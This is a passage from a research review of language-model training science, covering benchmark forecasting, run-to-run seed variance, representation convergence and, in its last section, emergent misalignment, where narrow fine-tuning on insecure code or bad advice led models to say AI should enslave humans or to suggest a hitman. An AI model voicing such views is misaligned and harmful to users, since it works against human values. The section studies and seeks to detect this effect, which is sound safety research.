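An option with a probability of 0.4 is chosen over three others at 0.2 each, but not over a single one at 0.5. Now suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.02 to 0.04, which lowers the loss on that answer by one bit, but also raises that of the only other option from 0.01 to 0.05. The correct option's share falls from 67% to 44%, so the model switches to the wrong answer. A forecaster who tracked only the correct option's probability would have expected an improvement.

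The team measured this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the division in step 2, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the final right-or-wrong scores correlated with compute even more weakly. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation, because that score also depends on the wrong options. Three of the same researchers had used the Brier score in 2023 to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, so a metric can smooth a curve without making individual results easier to predict.

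These fluctuations do not simply cancel out over many questions, because each result depends on the strongest competing option. The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as models grow, so Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option's probability separately. They leave open whether this would work, because a wrong option's probability can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the right option's probability is the same.

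### How well current forecasts work

Despite these problems, average benchmark scores can be quite regular within one family of models. A team at Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, they could describe the accuracy $Q$ on each benchmark by

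$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a model that scores 20% will score about 40% with 6.7 times as much compute. The researchers chose this formula because it fits, and do not offer a mechanism. It does follow from the exact-match calculation if the loss per token on the task falls as a power of compute, because $-\log Q$ is then $K\ell$.

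When fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Error relative to the score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
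| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4 |

Many earlier forecasts predicted a loss and then converted it into accuracy. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, two such methods had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. The two-step methods could fit the smaller runs well and still extrapolate badly, because errors from the first step carry over into the second.

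These results answer part of Wei's challenge, but the team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can predict how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. How well forecasts work may also depend on the task. OpenAI reported forecasting GPT-4's average performance on a programming benchmark from models with a thousandth of the compute, but noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review as finding that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolated reliably.

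Patel and colleagues look for signs of ability in models that cannot yet solve a task. They give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example whether the expert's token was among its top five predictions. A model that cannot produce a solution may still predict important steps in one it is given. The researchers take ten such measurements and average each with eight different weightings, giving 80 proxy metrics.

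The team used these proxies to predict accuracy from early training checkpoints over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. They also used a combination of proxies to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. The rank correlation with the models' actual scores averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The team had tuned the combination on other benchmarks, but partly with the same models, so the test is less demanding than one with new models. A correct ranking also doesn't show when a model will reach a particular score.

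Fine-tuning offers a more direct way to predict when an ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and co-authors gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They measured how that scale changed with the amount of extra training data, then extrapolated to almost no extra data. In some cases, they could predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This is useful, but a new generation of models can use far more than four times the compute of the last.

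Loss is a good guide to ability when little else differs between models. Du and colleagues found that loss predicted performance well among models with the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. Patel and colleagues found only a weak correlation between web-text loss and reasoning scores, probably because they compared six model families with different kinds of further training.

### A steady index and a fast benchmark in 2026

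Recent progress looks smooth or abrupt depending on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise only slightly faster than that trend.

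Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information from the test to the model and carries out the model's actions. The foundation treats the standard-harness result as the one to use for comparing models.

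Both patterns can be real, because an index can rise steadily while scores on individual benchmarks rise sharply at different times. Average loss can likewise fall smoothly while a model learns separate skills. Scores on puzzles that require many correct moves in a row could also rise late and rapidly, for the same reason that exact-match scores can.

But the ARC-AGI-3 results are not evidence of a jump with scale, because they follow the best model over time, and those models came from two companies and differed in much more than size. Training data alone can make an ability appear or disappear. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of web text, instead of a mixture with added code and maths, the models scored at chance on code and maths tests, even with training budgets that had produced some ability when the mixture was used. Changes to later training, such as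 reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, could have a similar effect.

Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a second that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working context. The model's parameters were the same in both cases.

Isolating the effect of scale would require models of many closely spaced sizes, trained and tested the same way, with several seeds at each size and enough questions to detect rare successes. Much of the original debate relied on much less evidence. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

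## How much trained models differ from one run to the next

Many results in this field come from a single training run per setting, so chance may have contributed to them. Models retrained with a new random seed usually end with almost the same average loss, but they can answer many individual questions differently. On some skills, some of the models succeed and the rest fail completely.

### Average loss hardly varies

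In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters for 16 passes over 200 million tokens of web text. They measured how much the final loss varied across five runs in each of three conditions.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of final loss |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting parameters only | 0.0076 |
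| Data order only | 0.0072 |

The loss was about 3.6, judging by the team's fitted curve, so runs typically differed by about 0.2%. If the two sources of chance simply added up, changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, but a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that even a slight disturbance to training produces most of the variation in final loss.

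Models with nearly equal loss can still make different predictions. The team showed this by averaging the predictions of several models that differed only in their seeds, a combination called an ensemble. The loss fell towards an estimated 3.34 as they added models, whereas averaging would have changed nothing if every run had learned the same function. That limit is about 0.26 below the loss of a single model, a gap roughly 30 times the standard deviation between runs. An ensemble of three had a lower loss than the estimated limit for one model of unlimited size trained on the same text.

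For example, suppose two models each give the right token a probability of 0.5, so each has a loss of 1 bit. The first gives 0.45 to wrong token X and 0.05 to wrong token Y, and the second does the reverse. The ensemble averages their log probabilities and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. This gives the right token 0.625 and lowers the loss to 0.68 bits. The models' mistakes partly cancel because they favour different wrong tokens.

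Changing either the starting parameters or the data order gave most of this benefit, and data order helped slightly more. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that several features of the data are each enough to get most examples right. Under this theory, a single network tends to learn one of these features, and chance determines which.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced a much larger set of repeats by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues used these runs and the five originals, each 143,000 steps long, to study when abilities appear.

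At a given model size, accuracy and the timing of learning were mostly consistent across seeds. Scores began to improve after about 1,000 steps at every size. Scores on probes for linguistic information, such as parts of speech and names, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. These results show that the runs encode similar amounts of information, but not that they encode it in the same way. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found another regularity in 18 Pythia runs, including some of the new ones. Early in training, literary texts moved the parameters towards their final values more than scientific and technical texts did, while later in training the scientific and technical texts had the larger effect.

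Individual answers varied much more than accuracy. Van der Wal's team compared the multiple-choice answers of each run with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training. If there are four options and each run spreads its answers evenly over them, $p_e$ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs agree on only 62.5% of questions. The team suspects that the early peak arose because all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answers, so it probably does not reflect shared knowledge.

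Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with large spikes in the loss. To see what had gone wrong, the team described every checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs went through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later fell back to an earlier one.

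This departure began long before accuracy suffered, but it was not a usable warning, because a run's final accuracy could not be predicted reliably until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. The evidence is also limited. There are only ten runs at this size, and two are far worse than the rest, so any statistic that separates those two will seem to predict accuracy well.

### Larger swings on benchmarks

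*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that chance causes more trouble. Its models, which had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, differed by 2 to 4% in benchmark accuracy because of their starting parameters or data order. Allen-Zhu warns that many published improvements from new architectures are no larger than this.

Scores can swing this much even when the loss is steady. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 500 of them each run is equally likely to be right or wrong, independently of other runs. The standard deviation of the score is then about 1.1 percentage points, and about one pair of runs in five will differ by more than 2 points. Neither run in such a pair is meaningfully better, since a new set of questions could reverse their order.

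Such differences shrink as the number of questions grows. On some tasks, however, the runs have learned different things, and adding more questions will not remove the gap.

### When runs split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small Transformers on tasks that require applying a rule to longer inputs than those in training. For addition, they trained models on lengths up to 35 and tested them at length 40, using 200 seeds for each model size. For counting, models had to write out all the numbers between two given ones. The researchers trained these models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds per size.

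At many model sizes, the addition scores formed two separate groups, one low and one high. As models grew, a gradual rise in the chance of success made the most common score jump suddenly from low to high. The average score across all runs rose more smoothly, and for the most part so did the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score among those runs.

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0. Small models succeed 10% of the time, medium ones 50% and large ones 90%, so the average scores are 9%, 45% and 81%. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see one of these patterns:

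| Small model's score (%) | Medium model's score (%) | Large model's score (%) | Chance of this pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 40.5 |
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 40.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 0.5 |

In 81% of cases, the graph is flat except for a single jump. Two researchers who both see a jump will disagree half the time about the model size where it happens. The medium models average 45%, but no run of any size scores close to that.

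Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in their real data. When they connected runs that shared a seed number across model sizes, some seeds gave a sharp jump and others a nearly straight line. Only the number links the runs in each curve, because the same seed produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes.

On the addition task, however, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer. One-layer models failed the longer counting test at every width and with every seed, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that each skill requires a minimum capacity. Just above that minimum, most runs still fail, so an experiment with few seeds will tend to overestimate it. If 10% of runs succeed at a given size,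 all ten runs in a set will fail about 35% of the time.

When runs succeed or fail by chance, larger models can also have a lower average score even though their successful runs score higher. In the counting task, the average score of four-layer models fell and then rose again as the models got wider, but the average among successful runs kept rising. For example, if failed runs score zero, and the share of successful runs drops from 80% to 50% while their average score rises from 70% to 90%, the overall average falls from 56% to 45%.

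### Is the split an effect of scoring?

Exact-match scoring can exaggerate small differences, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. They took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst in each test sequence, then averaged these losses over sequences. The addition runs still formed two groups at the sizes where accuracy had split most clearly. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out.

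They found a similar split in larger language models. Training 80 of those from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most of the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the versions split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all the versions scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently with only 10% exam questions.

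Across the models, the exam loss also split into groups, while the training loss had a single peak. Runs with equally good average loss can therefore differ completely on one skill. The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for full training because all 80 versions shared most of their pretrained weights. The main division was also between models that answered multiple-choice questions properly and those that didn't, so it is weak evidence about how knowledge varies from run to run.

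A third experiment trained small Transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. "The dog can run" becomes "Can the dog run?" whether the rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front or to move the first one, because "can" is both. The rules give different results for "The dog who can't swim can run". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Can the dog who can't swim run?", and moving the first one gives "Can't the dog who swim can run?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, though the models also copied statements whose structure could favour one or the other.

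Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0. Each six-layer model was therefore more consistent, but the six-layer models differed more from each other. The average score could also change abruptly. It jumped from near zero to 80% when statements favouring the correct rule reached 10% of the copying examples, which is too sudden to be a gradual change in the odds of a model learning that rule.

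### Whether runs reach the same parameters

Two runs that behave alike could still work differently inside. One test is to measure the loss along the straight line between their parameters, $(1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B$, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the solutions have linear mode connectivity. Kim and colleagues tried the midpoint by averaging the weights of separately pretrained models. The averaged model scored close to guessing on benchmarks, although an ensemble, which averages predictions instead, had worked well for models of the same kind. Averaging weights did work for models that had continued training from a shared pretrained model, and it slightly beat an ensemble.

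Two networks can compute the same function even if averaging their weights produces a network that performs badly. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of $x$ as ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$), with incoming weights of 1 and −1. A second network may have the same units in the opposite order, with weights of −1 and 1. The averaged weights are both zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, and nothing makes two runs end up with the same one. Low-loss paths between separately trained networks, which Wilson counts among the distinctive features of deep learning, may also curve around regions of high loss that a straight line crosses.

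### Whether runs reach the same representations

Researchers can avoid the problem of ordering by comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. In 2024, Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become larger and more capable, even between image models and text models.

The evidence depends on how one measures similarity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the strengths of all the pairwise similarities at once. Mutual nearest neighbours finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in both networks and counts how many they share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise such scores in two ways:

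- Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. With 1,000 inputs, two sets of unrelated random features score about 0.09 on average if each has 100 dimensions, and about 0.5 if each has 1,000. For mutual neighbours the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ with $n$ inputs, or about 1% with ten neighbours, whatever the width.
- Deeper networks offer more layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest chance score tends to be higher for the deeper models.

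Their correction repeats the whole comparison after shuffling which inputs correspond. If $T$ is the real score for the best pair of layers and $c$ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{T-c}{1-c},\;0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $c$ is 0.5. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models mostly disappeared for CKA and other global measures. It remained for measures of which inputs are neighbours, but the distances between neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on little beyond which inputs are close to each other.

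Two replies followed within months. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that CKA differs from mutual neighbours in two ways, since it is global and depends on exact distances. They built a global measure that ignores exact distances, using the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The trees of different models shared more links as the models grew, even after calibration. The trend weakened for both neighbours and trees when distances also had to match.

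Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this tree measure mostly repeats the information given by each input's single nearest neighbour. This is expected because the tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. The researchers also argue that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question.

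The best-supported finding is that models agree on which inputs are neighbours, since it holds in all three analyses. These studies compare different models, often trained on different kinds of data, and do not directly measure how similar one model is across random seeds. Two networks could also agree on the neighbours of test inputs but follow different rules on unusual inputs.

### How much of the starting point survives

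Long training might erase any differences between runs that come from their starting parameters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* tests a related question by varying the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 in nine-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with ten seeds at each value.

Plain SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128 fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every weight scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed this gap. With Adam and two similar optimisers, the gap was only 4 to 5 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

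The paper attributes forgetting to the total regularisation over a run, not the number of epochs. For weight decay of strength $\lambda$, this total is $\lambda\sum_k\eta_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and an average learning rate of 0.005, it reaches 5 after 100,000 steps. Weight decay alone would then shrink the starting weights to $e^{-5}$ of their original size, or less than 1%. With no weight decay and a tiny learning rate, there is very little to erase the starting weights.

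Even when training erases the effect of the starting weights' scale, the result can still depend on the seed. Kim and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter models with 16 times the usual weight decay, and averaging the predictions of models trained from different seeds still lowered the loss considerably. A good training recipe can make a model's quality independent of its starting point even though the function it learns still depends on that starting point.

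### Repeats at frontier scale

None of these studies repeats a training run at the scale of a leading model. Van der Wal's team stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention an earlier set of ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. The computing needed for training grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, so each of those runs took about 12 times as much as the largest PolyPythias run.

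Researchers often train even moderately sized models only once. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a new training method on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and trained each model once because of the expense. In their main comparison, the method raised average accuracy over ten benchmarks from 55.7% to 56.7%. Gao and colleagues argue that the variance between runs should be low, and an average over ten benchmarks is steadier than a single score. But the changes on individual benchmarks ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.2, and with one run per method we can't tell which of these changes would recur in other runs.

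In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, success usually became more common as models grew, so a skill that appears in only some training runs of a small model may appear in nearly every run of a leading one. The leading model could still have other skills or faults that only some runs would produce. If one of these appears in a tenth of runs, a developer would have to train the model 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

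## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly

Developers change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small, specialised dataset. The updates work as they did in the original training, but developers often keep the original weights fixed and train only a small low-rank correction to them, a method called LoRA.

We should expect training on one task to have some side effects on others, because they use the same parameters. The neural tangent kernel gives the size of these effects as long as the network stays close to its linear approximation. But it doesn't explain why, in one well-studied case, the side effects form a pattern across unrelated topics.

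### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the same group first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. They call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or the developers' intentions.

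A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three kinds of control model did not show the same broad change:

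- Some models trained on secure code instead.
- Others trained on the same insecure code, but the requests asked for it, for instance for a class on security.
- The rest trained to comply with harmful requests. They did comply, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

The insecure code was identical when the requests asked for it, so the code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant's answers imply.

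### How much the effect varies

The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The form of a question also affects how often these models give misaligned answers. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in a Python template, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. They also trained models on number sequences that another model had produced when told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. The models trained on them gave the most misaligned answers when a question had the same layout as the training examples.

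Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, using two seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with only one.

Other data have stronger effects than insecure code. Reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, although the test included questions about safety and harm, so the training was less narrow relative to the test. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts outside those subjects. So the low success rate with insecure code doesn't mean that small models are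 immune.

### Why a broad change can be the cheaper one

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for this broad change. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. If a malicious speaker would plausibly give the answers in the fine-tuning data, strengthening the model's tendency to imitate that speaker lowers the loss. The model then behaves badly on other subjects too, because that speaker would.

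A small calculation shows why training might strengthen a general trait more than a narrow rule. Suppose the model's tendency to write insecure code is $s=3g+n$, where $g$ is the strength of a general trait that pretraining has already built and $n$ is the strength of a new rule that applies only to code. Both start at 0, and training has to bring $s$ to 1. The slope for $g$ is three times the slope for $n$, so gradient descent raises $g$ three times as fast and stops at $g=0.3$ and $n=0.1$, with the trait accounting for 90% of the increase in $s$.

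The narrow solution, $g=0$ and $n=1$, fits equally well but needs ten times the total squared weight. The training data contain no other subjects, so the loss has no term to keep $g$ small. The same reasoning could explain the result of the control in which users asked for insecure code. A well-meaning assistant would also write that code, so strengthening a malicious trait would lower the loss much less.

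*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work arguing that the broad solution has lower loss and is more stable than one limited to the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a search for a narrower solution using different learning schedules. The search found no strong run that was better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that training does not easily reach such a solution, though it doesn't show that none exists.

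*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a competing explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, as we would expect if erosion were the cause. But Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, which had received no safety training, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Erosion may add to the effect, but it cannot be the only cause.

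### Persona features

To test their mechanism, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, here 2.1 million. They searched for the responsible features in three steps:

1. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates whose activation had increased.
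2. They added each candidate's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, to see which ones caused misaligned answers. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
3. They subtracted the strongest ones from the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour went away.

The most effective feature, named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other leading features respond to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

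*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features retrieved stories about villains and domination.

These features exist before fine-tuning, but that alone doesn't show fine-tuning needs them. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the original model the same answers after each of two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas. These subspaces overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random ones.

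Nadaf then removed this shared structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the structure to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. This would happen if the trait underlies both behaviours, but also if the removal blocked learning from these data.

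He also found that the loss had ordinary curvature along the trait, about seven times as much in total as along comparable random directions. Unusual flatness, like that of the degenerate directions in singular learning theory, therefore doesn't explain why the trait changes easily.

### Is there one direction for misalignment?

Misalignment might correspond to a single direction in a model's activations, whatever data produced it, as Soligo, Turner and co-authors argued in 2025. They averaged activations to find this direction in each model, and the directions closely matched across models trained on different datasets.

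Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the match depends on the data's format. The table shows their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
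| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned, while removing the medical-advice direction made it less so. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

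Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. In their tests, a fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts that resembled its training data, whereas a model instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. This counts against a complete switch, but it is easier to reconcile with the finding by Wang and colleagues that different datasets strengthen different mixtures of features. For example, their insecure-code models were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Most of these results would fit an explanation in which fine-tuning strengthens a few related traits, each of which affects some prompts more than others.

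### How consistent the errors are

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona, the persona could still be an erratic one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be. For errors in general, Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence, the share of the error that varies from sample to sample. For each question $i$, bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much single answers scatter around that average:

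$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\big(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\big)}$$

Suppose a model passes a coding test with probability $p$. Its average squared error is $1-p$, of which $(1-p)^2$ is bias squared and $p(1-p)$ is variance, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, equals $p$. Raising the pass rate from 20% to 90% therefore raises incoherence from 20% to 90%. By the same calculation, if a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers to a question 20% of the time, 80% of that error is variance, even if every bad answer serves the same harmful aim.

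The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Incoherence rose with reasoning length. This could be because models reason for longer on harder questions, so the study also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-median reasoning were more incoherent, though about as accurate. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of them. So length itself may not be the cause, and unusually long reasoning could instead be a sign that an attempt is going badly.

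In the Qwen3 family, bias fell at similar rates on easy and hard questions as models grew, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones. Small Transformers trained to imitate an optimiser step by step showed the same imbalance. As their size increased, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, but a model that acts in the world often cannot repeat an action and average the results.

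Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will fail more through unpredictable accidents than through consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM objects, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that a model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent and still pursue harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a model would leave us in a much better situation, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion.

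RobertM's objection seems right about what the number means. The number measures how errors vary relative to a known correct answer, and a model that carries out a plan in many different ways could produce a lot of variance.

### What the training updates reveal in advance

The original result surprised even specialists, although anyone with the model could have computed every gradient. Since then, researchers have looked for warning signs.

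Some effects of fine-tuning can be predicted before it starts. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They calculated this from groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. The method ranks prompts by how badly fine-tuning will affect them, but it doesn't predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all.

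Wang and colleagues found an earlier sign of misalignment during fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only when at least 25% of health examples or 75% of code examples were bad. They knew which feature to watch because they had previously studied misaligned models.

It is less clear whether stopping training early can prevent misalignment while preserving the skill being taught. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided this and kept at least 90% of the skill. With medical advice, however, they could not avoid misalignment without losing more than a tenth of the skill. Betley and colleagues also saw the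 coding skill appear first, but it kept improving after misalignment began, so they doubt that early stopping is a simple remedy.

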